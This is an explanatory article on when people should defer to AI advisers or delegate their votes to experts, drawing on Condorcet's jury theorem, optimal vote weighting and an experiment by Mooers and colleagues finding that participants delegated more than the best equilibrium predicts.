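# Over-reliance on AI advisers of uncertain reliability in human decisions and oversight

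## What counts as deferring too much to an adviser?

Many people now take advice from AI systems without knowing how often that advice is right. Whether they should follow it depends on how good the adviser is, how good their own judgement is, and, when several people decide together, what the others do. Two bodies of research are relevant. In one, mostly from human–computer interaction and economics, experimenters give people advice from an AI and record whether they take it. In the other, from voting theory, researchers study groups whose members may hand their votes to a better-informed expert. The voting experiments used human experts, or experts with a stated probability of being right, so applying their results to AI advisers is an inference.

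The simplest case has one person, one AI adviser and one question with two possible answers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Participants looked at a photograph of a face and reported how likely it was that the person was over 21. An on-screen assistant then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. About half of them learned nothing about the assistant's accuracy, the probability that it picks the right answer. Economists call this unknown accuracy "ambiguity".

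### Four things a member of a group can do

Suppose a group decides the question by majority vote in a common-interest decision, meaning that every member wants the group to find the right answer. Members can vote on their own judgement, which is called voting by all if everyone does it. They can follow the advice by voting for the adviser's answer. They can delegate their vote to an expert, who casts it along with the expert's own. Or they can abstain and leave the decision to those who vote, each with one vote.

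*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compares delegation (the basis of liquid democracy), abstention and voting by all in a single model. Delegation moves weight only to experts, whereas abstention raises the weight of everyone who still votes. In a group of five with one expert, for example, one delegation gives the expert two of the five votes, while one abstention leaves four votes of equal weight.

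People who follow an AI's advice still cast their own votes, but the effect on the count is much like that of delegation. If three of five members adopt the same AI's answer, that answer wins however the other two vote. The parallel is imperfect because the AI has no vote of its own, whereas the experts in Mooers and colleagues' experiments were fellow participants who did.

### The rule for a lone decider

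Someone deciding alone cannot abstain, because there is nobody else to leave the decision to, and following the adviser is the same as delegating to it. They can only choose between their own judgement and the adviser's. Fok and Weld (2023) write in *In Search of Verifiability* that the best strategy is to rely on whichever party is most likely to have the correct answer. Mooers and colleagues reach the same conclusion from voting theory. They say that delegating would always be optimal if the only two involved were a person with an accuracy of 55% and an expert with an accuracy of 70%.

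The rule matters only when the person and the adviser disagree. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time, the adviser is right two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right and the person wrong in 0.67 × 0.40, or about 27%, of all cases. The person is right and the adviser wrong in 0.60 × 0.33, or 20%. The adviser is therefore right in about 57% of their disagreements, so following the adviser is slightly better.

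The rule still works when nobody states the adviser's accuracy. Suppose a person has seen the adviser get seven out of ten questions right, and beforehand thought every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then gives an expected accuracy of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or 0.67. This is a little below the observed 0.70 because the sample is small and the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. For a single decision, only the expected accuracy matters, even though the true accuracy could easily be 0.5 or 0.85. A person who is right 60% of the time should therefore follow the adviser. If the adviser had got six right, the expected accuracy would be 7/12, or 0.58, and the person should keep their own answer.

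This conclusion depends on the uniform prior. Someone else might start out suspecting that the adviser is no better than a coin, as firmly as if they had already seen it get ten questions right and ten wrong. After the same record of seven right in ten, they would estimate the adviser's accuracy at 18/32, or 0.56, and should trust themselves instead. Kovach and colleagues make the general point that when people do not know how the advice is produced, there is no unique Bayesian benchmark without further assumptions about what they believe. Anyone who claims that people defer too much to an adviser of unknown accuracy therefore has to say which beliefs would have justified deferring less.

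Average accuracy is also a crude guide when the person has more information about the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can err in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The rule compares each party's chance of being right on this particular question, given everything the person can see. If the person can see nothing relevant beyond the two track records, they should follow the more accurate party every time, and they will then do exactly as well as that party.

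### Why a wrong outcome does not prove a bad decision

A person who sensibly follows an adviser that is right two times in three will share its errors the other third of the time. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading that person's reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the adviser could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew.

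They argue against grading reliance by outcome with examples. In one, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the AI gives the same recommendation on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, relying on the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. In another, a person with a historical accuracy of 60% is unsure and defers to an AI with an accuracy of 99.999%, but this happens to be one of the AI's rare mistakes. Grading by outcome counts the deference as a fault, which is hard to accept. This affects how to interpret the experiments, because most of the standard measures grade by outcome.

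### Three yardsticks

The most common yardstick counts wrong advice accepted. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Even so, the field disagrees about which cases belong in the count. Ten of the 22 experiments take what the review calls the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Ten take the "appropriateness" view, which also looks at what the person thought beforehand. (The other two ask whether the AI's influence left the decision better or worse.) With two possible answers there are eight combinations:

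| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
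| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The top row shows the problem with the traditional view. It counts people as over-relying if they were already wrong, got the same wrong answer from the AI and kept their answer, even though the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this by counting over-reliance only when a person starts out right, gets wrong advice and switches, on the grounds that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the AI agree from the start. The appropriateness view yields two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Measuring either rate requires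 people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

Some studies use simpler measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction (how often people drop their first answer for the AI's), the weight of advice (how far they move towards it on a continuous scale) and the accuracy of the person and AI together. The switch fraction alone doesn't show whether people were wise to switch, since 80% could be far too high with a poor adviser and too low with a good one.

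A measure of "appropriate reliance" can mislead because people can raise their score by following a mostly accurate AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. The share of trials with appropriate reliance (right advice accepted or wrong advice overridden) rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as participants received more detailed advice and explanations. Participants followed the AI more often but did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. A participant who accepted all the advice without looking at the task would have scored 75%.

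Another test of over-reliance is whether people follow advice more often than its accuracy warrants. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares this with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person above that level over-relies and a person below it under-relies, however individual cases turn out. If the only information is the average accuracy of the person and of the AI, the rational level is 1 when the AI is more accurate and 0 when the person is.

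The two measures can contradict each other. In the earlier example of a person with 60% accuracy and an adviser with 67%, the adviser is right in about 57 of every 100 disagreements. If the person follows the adviser in 70 of them, with no ability to tell when it is right, they will accept wrong advice about 30 times and reject right advice about 17 times. By the count of errors, over-reliance is the larger fault. Yet the person follows the adviser too little, since they end up right about 53 times and would have been right about 57 times by always following it. Guo and colleagues see the same contradiction in published work, where a human–AI team does worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but most of the lost performance comes from accepting the AI's mistakes.

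One approach splits the loss from misusing advice into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it when one's own answer was more likely to be right. In a reanalysis of an experiment with questions from the Law School Admission Test, participants followed the AI more than was best, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which can be reduced by helping people recognise bad advice, while telling them to trust the AI less would do little.

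A group over-delegates when its members delegate more often than would maximise the group's chance of being right. Mooers and colleagues measure this against the best equilibrium, the most successful voting plan among those in which no member could gain by changing only their own choice. A member can meet the lone decider's standard and still over-delegate. For example, someone who is right 55% of the time should defer to an expert who is right 70% of the time when only the two of them are involved, but should keep and use their vote in one of the study's five-member games.

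### Condorcet's jury theorem

The group needs a yardstick of its own because a majority can be more accurate than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group chooses between two answers by majority. The theorem has two conditions:

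1. Every member has the same accuracy, and it is above one half.
2. The members are right or wrong independently, so that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about the others.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and with more tosses the favoured side is more likely to come up most often. If each member's accuracy is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

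If each member of a group of three is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) notes that the probabilities can be multiplied this way only because the judgements are independent. With five such members, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* reports that it passes 80% at seventeen members.

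If an adviser's accuracy is 67%, each of the five members, deciding alone, ought to follow it. But if all five do, the group is right only 67% of the time, because five copies of one answer carry no more evidence than one. If they all ignore the adviser and vote on their own judgement, the group is right 68% of the time, and with seventeen members the advantage of ignoring it grows to about 13 percentage points. Some deference does help. If exactly one of the five follows the adviser, and the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to those of the other members, the group is right 71% of the time. With two followers the figure is 70%, and with three it falls to 67% because the adviser's answer always wins.

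The theorem's independence condition is easily violated. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can still push votes the same way, including shared evidence such as a witness's report. If the witness is lying, many jurors go wrong together. Because of such correlated errors, the encyclopedia rejects the idea that a very large group becomes infallible, though it defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

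An adviser that everyone hears is a common cause of the same sort. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model users who judge a news story one after another, each seeing the same AI verdict and the judgements of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's private impression, the first user follows the AI regardless of their own impression. The second user therefore learns nothing new from the first user's judgement and follows the AI too, as does every later user. Each user correctly applies the rule for someone deciding alone, but their judgements reveal none of their private evidence to the others.

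## Why can delegating to a better-informed expert make a group less accurate?

Delegation can help or harm the same group, depending on how many members delegate. For example, suppose five people must choose between two answers. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to one of the answers. The expert has an accuracy of 0.70, two other members have 0.68, and two weak members have 0.52, hardly better than a coin flip. The signals err independently, and everyone who votes follows their own signal.

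| What the two weak members do | How the votes fall | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote | Five members, one vote each | 0.720 |
| One delegates, one votes | Expert two, three others one each | 0.738 |
| Both delegate | Expert three, two others one each | 0.700 |
| One abstains, one votes | Four members, one vote each | 0.713 |
| Both abstain | Three members, one vote each | 0.767 |

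A check of these figures starts with the three better-informed members. All three are right with probability 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.324. Exactly two are right with probability 0.70 × (2 × 0.68 × 0.32) + 0.30 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.443, and exactly one is right with probability 0.70 × 0.32 × 0.32 + 0.30 × (2 × 0.68 × 0.32) = 0.202.

If both weak members abstain, the group is right whenever at least two of the three better-informed members are, so its accuracy is 0.324 + 0.443 = 0.767. If everyone votes, the group is still right whenever all three better-informed members are. If only two of them are right, at least one weak member must also be right, which has probability 1 − 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.770. If only one is right, both weak members must also be right, which has probability 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.270. The group's accuracy when everyone votes is therefore 0.324 + 0.443 × 0.770 + 0.202 × 0.270 = 0.720.

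When one weak member delegates, the expert has two of the five votes. The group is then right if the expert is right and at least one of the other three voters agrees, or if the expert is wrong and all three others are right. The probability of this is 0.70 × (1 − 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.48) + 0.30 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.52 = 0.738. When both weak members delegate, the expert has three votes and always wins, so the group's accuracy equals the expert's, 0.700.

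Two delegations therefore make the group less accurate than if nobody had delegated. The weak members' own signals are almost worthless, so losing them barely reduces accuracy. Accuracy falls mainly because the two members at 0.68 still vote but can no longer affect the result.

### How much weight an expert should have

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a group makes the best use of its members' signals if it weights each member's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's accuracy. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each signal multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

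With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 0.847, the two members at 0.68 have 0.754 each, and the two weak members have 0.080 each. The expert's signal therefore counts as much as about ten and a half weak signals, but only 1.12 signals from a member at 0.68. The two members at 0.68 have a combined weight of 1.508, which exceeds the 1.007 of the expert and both weak members. Under these weights, which are the best possible, any two of the three better-informed members decide the outcome when they agree, and the weak members never change it. The same rule applies when both weak members abstain, so the resulting accuracy of 0.767 is the highest that any way of counting these five signals can achieve.

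Delegation can't follow this rule exactly because it can only move whole votes. The expert should have 1.12 times the weight of a member at 0.68, but one delegated vote gives the expert twice that member's weight. The expert and the remaining weak member can then outvote the two members at 0.68, even though their signals have a combined weight of only 0.927, compared with 1.508 for the other two. The group still gains from one delegation, because when everyone votes, two nearly random votes get far too much weight, and delegation removes one of them.

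Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, work out how many members of an odd-sized group should delegate to a single expert when all the other members are equally accurate. The number is the expert's weight (the log odds of being correct) divided by an ordinary member's weight, rounded down, minus one for the vote the expert already has. Votes beyond a bare majority make no difference. If the expert is right with probability 0.70 and the others with probability 0.60, the ratio is 2.09, so exactly one member should delegate. If the others were at 0.61, the ratio would be 1.89 and nobody should delegate.

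The expertise needed to justify delegation does not depend on the size of the group, because a delegated vote matters only when it changes the result. In a group of nine, the first delegation changes the result only if the delegating member is one of five who disagree with the expert, while the other three agree with the expert. Three ordinary signals on each side cancel, leaving two ordinary signals against the expert's one, so the expert's signal must be worth at least two ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, a second delegation is justified only if the expert's signal is worth at least three.

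In this group of nine, the group is right with probability 0.757 when everyone votes. One delegation raises that to 0.759, but with two, three and four delegations it falls to 0.741, 0.716 and 0.700. The second delegation therefore leaves the group about 1.6 percentage points less accurate than if everyone had voted, a much larger change than the gain of about 0.2 points from the first.

### When a vote matters

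Voting theorists call a vote pivotal when it changes the result. A member who cares only about the group's decision can ignore cases where their vote wouldn't change it. This leads to an argument for abstaining.

Suppose one weak member of the original five has already abstained and the other is deciding whether to vote. The three better-informed members will reach a majority on their own, by 3–0 or 2–1. The weak member's vote can affect the result only if it joins a lone dissenter, creating a tie that a coin toss settles. This happens in about 32 of every 100 decisions. The two-vote majority was right in about 21 of them and wrong in about 11. Voting therefore puts a right decision at risk about twice as often as it gives the group a chance to escape a wrong one, and it lowers the group's accuracy from 0.767 to 0.713.

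In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. Companies bidding for an oil lease each estimate its value, and the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. A careful bidder therefore considers what must be true if their bid wins, and a careful voter does the same for the case where their vote decides the outcome.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, an electorate chooses between the status quo and an alternative that may turn out to be expensive. At least one voter knows which is better, and the others know only that the status quo is better with probability 0.9. If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, one of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only when the alternative is better. So whenever an uninformed vote for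 the status quo changes the result, it is a mistake, even though the voter was 90% sure. The uninformed can't solve this by all switching to the alternative, since each would then want to switch back. If they abstain, the informed voters decide. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that uninformed voters who are indifferent between the two candidates do strictly better by abstaining, even when voting takes no time, money or effort.

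Their voters know either everything or nothing beyond the shared odds. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, lets accuracy take any value from 0.5 to 1, so practically everyone has some useful evidence. The less accurate still abstain, but fewer do so than one might expect. In a very large electorate, even a well-informed person has a great many better-informed peers, yet in simple examples 50 to 60% of people still vote, including some of below-average accuracy. A vote changes the outcome only when the others are split to within a vote or so. In a group of three, such a split is a strong hint that the decisive voter is on the wrong side, but among millions it is only weak evidence about which side is right. McMurray also proves that this turnout is best for the electorate. Forcing everyone to vote would make its decisions worse by giving good and bad signals equal weight.

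A common objection is that real voters don't think about pivotal votes, which are very rare in large elections. McMurray replies that they don't need to, because the equilibrium is also the best outcome for everybody. A voter can ask which kinds of people ought to vote and then follow their own advice. *The Marginal Voter's Curse* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2014) also drops the assumption that only pivotal votes count. If the winning margin also influences policy, poorly informed voters still have a reason to abstain, because their votes dilute the information in the total.

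Abstaining requires coordination. In the group of five, accuracy rises from 0.720 to 0.767 if both weak members abstain, but falls to 0.713 if only one does. Four voters can tie, and a tie is settled by a coin toss, which is right half the time, whereas the missing vote was right 52% of the time. Everyone voting and both weak members abstaining are therefore both equilibria, because in either case no member can raise the group's accuracy by changing only their own choice. Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, find the same two kinds of equilibrium in standing committees whose members are unequally informed.

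### A model with private accuracies

In the group of five, everyone's accuracy was common knowledge. Mooers and colleagues assume that members know less. Everyone knows who the experts are and that each expert has the same accuracy p. Each non-expert also knows their own accuracy, but knows only that the other non-experts' accuracies are independent draws from a given distribution between 0.50 and p, so no non-expert is better than an expert. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and members cannot talk to one another.

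Members can either vote or delegate under one voting rule, and either vote or abstain under the other. Each delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. The majority of votes cast decides the outcome, and a coin toss breaks ties. Mooers and colleagues look for equilibria in which all non-experts follow the same strategy.

In every such equilibrium, experts always vote, since an expert who delegated to another expert would waste a signal without finding a better one. Non-experts vote if their accuracy is above some threshold and delegate (or abstain) if it is below. There is a single threshold because the group uses a non-expert's signal only if they vote, and its chance of being right then rises with their accuracy. So if voting is worthwhile at one level of accuracy, it is worthwhile at every higher level.

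The threshold can be well below the experts' accuracy. Some members then vote to give the group the best chance of being right, even though they know an expert's signal is better than theirs. Raising the threshold shifts power to better-informed people but reduces the evidence in the count.

### The theorem and its proof

In their main theoretical result, Mooers and colleagues compare delegation and abstention with voting by all, for any finite group with at least one expert and at least two non-experts, and any continuous distribution of accuracies from 0.50 up to p. When members may delegate, there is always an equilibrium with some delegation that makes the group strictly more accurate than voting by all. When members may abstain instead, voting by all is in some groups more accurate than every equilibrium in which anyone abstains. Neither delegation nor abstention is always better than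 the other.

The proof for delegation begins with the best plan, which is the threshold that gives the group its highest chance of being right. Such a plan exists because the group's accuracy varies continuously with the threshold over a closed range. The economist Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that a plan like this must also be an equilibrium. All members want the same thing, so if one could gain by changing their choice, the whole group would gain, and the plan would not have been the best.

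It is not an equilibrium for every member to vote directly. Suppose everyone else does, and consider a member whose accuracy is barely above one half. In an odd-sized group, this member's choice matters only if the others are evenly split. In that case, their own vote is right about half the time, while delegating to an expert does better because the expert is more likely than not to be on the right side.

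For instance, when an ordinary member of a group of five with one expert is deciding whether to delegate, an even split among the other four puts the expert and one ordinary member against two ordinary members. One ordinary signal on each side cancels, leaving the expert against one ordinary member. If the expert is right with probability 0.70 and ordinary members with probability 0.60 on average, the expert's side is right with probability 0.70 × 0.40 / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.61. Delegating is therefore better than voting with a 0.50 chance of being right. This means that everyone voting is not an equilibrium, so it cannot be the best plan. The best plan must include some delegation and be strictly more accurate than everyone voting.

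The argument works only if some members' signals are close to worthless, although such members can be very rare. In an odd-sized group with one expert at 0.70, delegation cannot help if every non-expert's accuracy is above about 0.604, because the expert's signal is then worth less than any two non-experts' signals combined.

For abstention the argument fails in odd-sized groups. If everyone else votes, the same barely informed member can abstain and leave an even split to a coin toss. But the coin is right half the time and so is the member, so there is nothing to gain. Voting by all is therefore an equilibrium, and it may even be the best one. (In even-sized groups abstention does carry the guarantee. If everyone else votes there, one side is always ahead, and one more vote can matter only by turning a one-vote majority into a tie. A barely informed member does better to leave that majority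 alone.)

Mooers and colleagues give a counterexample with one expert and two non-experts whose accuracies tend to be close to the expert's. In one version, the expert's accuracy is 0.70 and the non-experts' accuracies average 0.65. If everyone votes, the group is right with probability 0.741. In the only equilibrium with any abstention, both non-experts abstain, so the group's accuracy falls to 0.700. Delegation does better than abstention here because, by the theorem, it has an equilibrium with accuracy above 0.741. Abstention does slightly better in a group of nine with one expert at 0.70 and the others spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70. The best equilibrium there reaches 0.770 with abstention and 0.768 with delegation, compared with 0.757 when everyone votes.

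### Predictions for groups of five and fifteen

Mooers and colleagues calculated the best equilibria for the two group sizes they later used in the laboratory. In both, experts have an accuracy of 0.70, and the other members' accuracies are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70.

| | 5 members, 1 expert | 15 members, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Voting by all:** group accuracy | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| **Delegation:** delegate if accuracy is below | 0.543 | 0.532 |
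| Share of non-experts who delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Group accuracy | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| **Abstention:** abstain if accuracy is below | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Share of non-experts who abstain | 40% | 40% |
| Group accuracy | 0.724 | 0.849 |

In the group of fifteen, about two of the twelve non-experts should delegate, or about five should abstain if that is their option instead. The best abstention rate exceeded the best delegation rate in every numerical example Mooers and colleagues tried. They suggest that this is because delegation does more harm. Both choices remove a signal from the count, but delegation also concentrates votes among a few people.

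There are also worse equilibria. In the group of five, one is for all four non-experts to delegate. The expert then decides alone and is right with probability 0.700, and no member can change the result by taking back one vote. In the group of fifteen, delegation by all the non-experts is not an equilibrium, because the three experts may disagree and a single retained vote may then decide the result. Under abstention, both groups have an equilibrium in which only the experts vote, with an accuracy of 0.700 in the group of five and 0.784 in the group of fifteen.

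Only a narrow range of thresholds makes the group more accurate than it would be if everyone voted, and the range is especially narrow for delegation. If everyone in the group of five with an accuracy below 0.60 delegated, half the non-experts would be delegating and the group's accuracy would be 0.718, almost the same as if everyone voted. In the group of fifteen, the range is half as wide for delegation as for abstention, and delegating at the worst threshold lowers the group's accuracy by more than six times as much as delegating at the best threshold raises it.

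In these numerical examples, even the best use of either rule usually raises the chance of a right decision by only 1 to 3% compared with having everyone vote. The gain disappears in very large groups because, by Condorcet's theorem, a vote by everyone is already almost certain to be right. In examples where most members are almost as good as the experts, the gain from either rule is less than 0.1%, and having all the non-experts abstain can lower the chance of a right decision by up to 15%.

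Larger gains require an expert far better than everyone else. Mooers and colleagues describe a group of five in which one expert is right with probability 0.90 and the others with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.70. Both rules gain 14% there, but most of that gain doesn't depend on delegating carefully. Letting the expert decide alone raises the group's probability of being right from 0.786, when everyone votes, to 0.90, which is already a gain of 14%.

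### Allowing delegation and abstention together

Mooers and colleagues study delegation and abstention separately to compare them. Dhillon and colleagues let each member choose among voting, delegating and abstaining, and they include partisans, who want one answer regardless of the truth. Their central result is that the best equilibrium with all three options is at least as good as the best one without delegation. When members know each other's accuracies and preferences, this holds because every plan available without delegation is still available with it, and the best plan is an equilibrium for the members who want the right answer.

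In the group of five from the beginning of this section, delegation adds nothing to abstention, because the group already uses its signals perfectly when both weak members abstain. Delegation does help when the experts themselves differ in accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues give the example of four experts who are right with probability 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Under the logarithmic weights, the most accurate expert should be overruled only when the other three all disagree with that expert. If a fifth member who knows nothing delegates to the most accurate expert, that expert has two votes and the others have one each. Majority voting then follows this rule, and the group is right with probability 0.821. Without delegation, the best the group can do through abstention is to leave the decision to the three most accurate experts, whose majority is right with probability 0.807.

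When an uninformed member delegates their vote, the group loses no evidence. Dhillon and colleagues show that if a group has enough such members, their votes can bring the experts' weights close enough to the ideal that the group decides as well as one person who had seen all the signals. A later version of their work (2025) identifies a condition under which allowing both delegation and abstention is strictly better than allowing abstention alone. According to Mooers and colleagues, the condition is that members' accuracies differ enough.

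But extra options can also make the group less accurate. Dhillon and colleagues describe an equilibrium in the group of nine, where the expert's accuracy is 0.70 and the other eight members' is 0.60. Two members delegate to the expert, which is one too many. Three others delegate to fellow non-experts, which partly offsets the expert's extra weight, so the expert holds three votes and three ordinary members hold two each. No member can improve the result by changing only their own choice, yet the group is right with probability 0.720, compared with 0.757 if everyone had simply voted. In some equilibria, everyone delegates to the least accurate member.

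These coordination problems disappear if the expert is accurate enough. When the expert's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the other members, delegating to the expert can't hurt, whatever the others do, so nobody has to guess how many people have already delegated. In the first group of five, the other four weights add up to 1.67, so the expert would need an accuracy above 0.84. An AI adviser is not one of the five members, so its weight would have to exceed the combined weight of all five. This would take an accuracy above 0.925 if its errors were independent of theirs. That figure is an inference from the theory, since neither model includes an AI, and it assumes that the members know how accurate the adviser is.

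## Do people over-delegate when they know how accurate the experts are?

In theory, delegation makes a group more accurate only if few members delegate. To test whether people hold back in this way, Mooers and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Participants knew which members were experts and exactly how often the experts were right. Users of an AI system seldom know its accuracy so precisely, so this is an unusually easy case for judging when to defer.

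### Finding the prize

Participants joined by video call and played in groups of five with one expert, or groups of fifteen with three. In each round a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, with equal probability. Each participant then received a private message naming a colour and giving the probability that the message was right. This probability was 70% for experts and could be any whole percentage from 50 to 70 for everyone else. The box with the most votes became the group's choice.

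Experts had to vote. The other members could either vote or delegate in some games, and either vote or abstain in others. After each round, everyone learned where the prize was, how many votes each box had received and, usually, how many members had delegated or abstained. The computer then drew new experts and, if several groups were playing, reshuffled the groups.

The experiment had two designs, with 150 participants each. In Design 1, people played 20 rounds of one game and then 20 of another. Those who delegated or abstained never said which box they would have chosen, so the researchers could not observe what would have happened if everyone had voted. In Design 2, people played 40 rounds of a single game, and those who delegated or abstained also had to name a box, because each round had an even chance that the computer would count everybody's vote. Each design produced 240 group decisions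 per rule in groups of five and 120 in groups of fifteen.

### How often people gave up their vote

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium, where non-experts delegate about 22% of the time in groups of five and 16% in groups of fifteen. The study's regressions imply that participants delegated more than half the time in both designs. Abstention was much closer to the predicted 40%, with implied rates of about 35% to 50%.

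Inexperience does not explain the excess, since it persisted in the last ten rounds. People were not choosing at random either. About half followed the kind of rule the theory predicts, each always voting above some level of accuracy and never voting below it. In the last ten rounds, at least 80% fitted this pattern. For delegation, however, they typically set the level too high.

At every level of accuracy, people delegated more often than they abstained. The gap is especially informative among non-experts with an accuracy of 0.65 or more, because they would all vote in the best equilibrium under either rule.

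| Non-experts with an accuracy of 0.65 or more | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, when they could | 37% | 27% |
| Abstained, when they could | 9% | 13% |

In a group of five, a member who is right 65% of the time gains nothing by delegating, at least if the other non-experts who vote are right 60% of the time on average. If nobody else delegates, the expert's side is right 61% of the time in cases where the member's choice matters, by the earlier calculation, so the member does better by voting. If one other person has delegated, the choice matters only when both remaining non-experts disagree with the expert, and the expert is then right 51% of the time. If two or more have delegated, the expert already has a majority and the member's choice can't change the result.

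The 37% is an average of two very different numbers, about 15% in Design 1 and 60% in Design 2. Only 30 people played the delegation game in groups of five in Design 2, and four of them delegated every time, so a few individuals could have shifted the figure substantially. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because delegation was more common than abstention among these well-informed members in both designs and both group sizes.

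The over-delegation in groups of five does not appear to come from participants playing the other equilibrium, in which every non-expert delegates. Only 3 of 60 participants in Design 1 always delegated, along with the four in Design 2. Groups of fifteen have no such equilibrium, and people delegated too much there as well. Other members' delegation does not justify it either, since the more the others delegate, the less reason a member has to do the same.

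### Whether the groups did worse

Groups found the prize less often with delegation than when everyone voted in three of four comparisons, which covered two designs and two group sizes. In all four, groups whose members could abstain did as well as groups in which everyone voted, or slightly better. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The differences were always likely to be too small to detect. Even if all four non-experts in a group of five delegate, the group's accuracy falls only from 0.717 to 0.700. With 240 decisions, chance alone can easily move the observed success rate by almost six percentage points in either direction. Participants also could learn little from the feedback after every round about how much delegating reduced accuracy, because a loss of two percentage points over 40 rounds is less than one extra wrong decision.

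The comparison also depends on how people would have voted if they had not delegated. About 10% of the votes cast went against the voter's own message, mostly when the message was barely better than a coin toss. Design 1 has no votes from people who delegated or abstained, so Mooers and colleagues filled them in, assuming these people would have made such mistakes at the rate observed in the same game. The baseline of voting by all therefore includes people's errors, which makes it somewhat less accurate than it would be in theory.

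Only decisions in which two rules lead to different boxes can show which rule is better, and in each of those exactly one rule is right. Delegation led to the same box as voting by all in more than 70% of decisions, and abstention did so in more than 84%. For groups of five, that leaves roughly 60 of the 240 decisions in each design for comparing delegation with voting by all.

### The bootstrap

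Mooers and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result might vary from one sample to another. It treats the people in the experiment as a stand-in for the wider population and reruns the experiment many times on a computer, each time with people drawn at random from the original sample. The same person can be drawn more than once.

To simulate one session, the researchers' program drew 15 participants, each with all of their recorded choices. For each round, it picked three choices that these people had made as experts and twelve that they had made as non-experts, combined them into one group of fifteen or three groups of five, and worked out each group's decision. It drew another 15 people for each new session until it had as many decisions as the real experiment, 240 for groups of five or 120 for groups of fifteen. These decisions made up one replication,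 and the researchers produced 100,000 replications for each game in each design.

The program drew people at random and kept all of each person's choices together, because one person's choices resemble each other. Someone who likes to delegate does it round after round, so 40 choices by one person carry less information than single choices by 40 people. Drawing choices separately would have ignored this similarity and made the results look more certain than they are.

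In each replication, the researchers compared how often each rule was right, using only the disputed decisions. The table averages the results over the two designs, except in the first row, which gives a separate figure for each design.

| | Delegation, groups of 5 | Delegation, groups of 15 | Abstention, groups of 5 | Abstention, groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions in dispute with voting by all (Design 1, Design 2) | 23%, 28% | 20%, 24% | 15%, 17% | 15%, 14% |
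| Share of replications in which voting by all did better | 70% | 67% | 44% | 31% |
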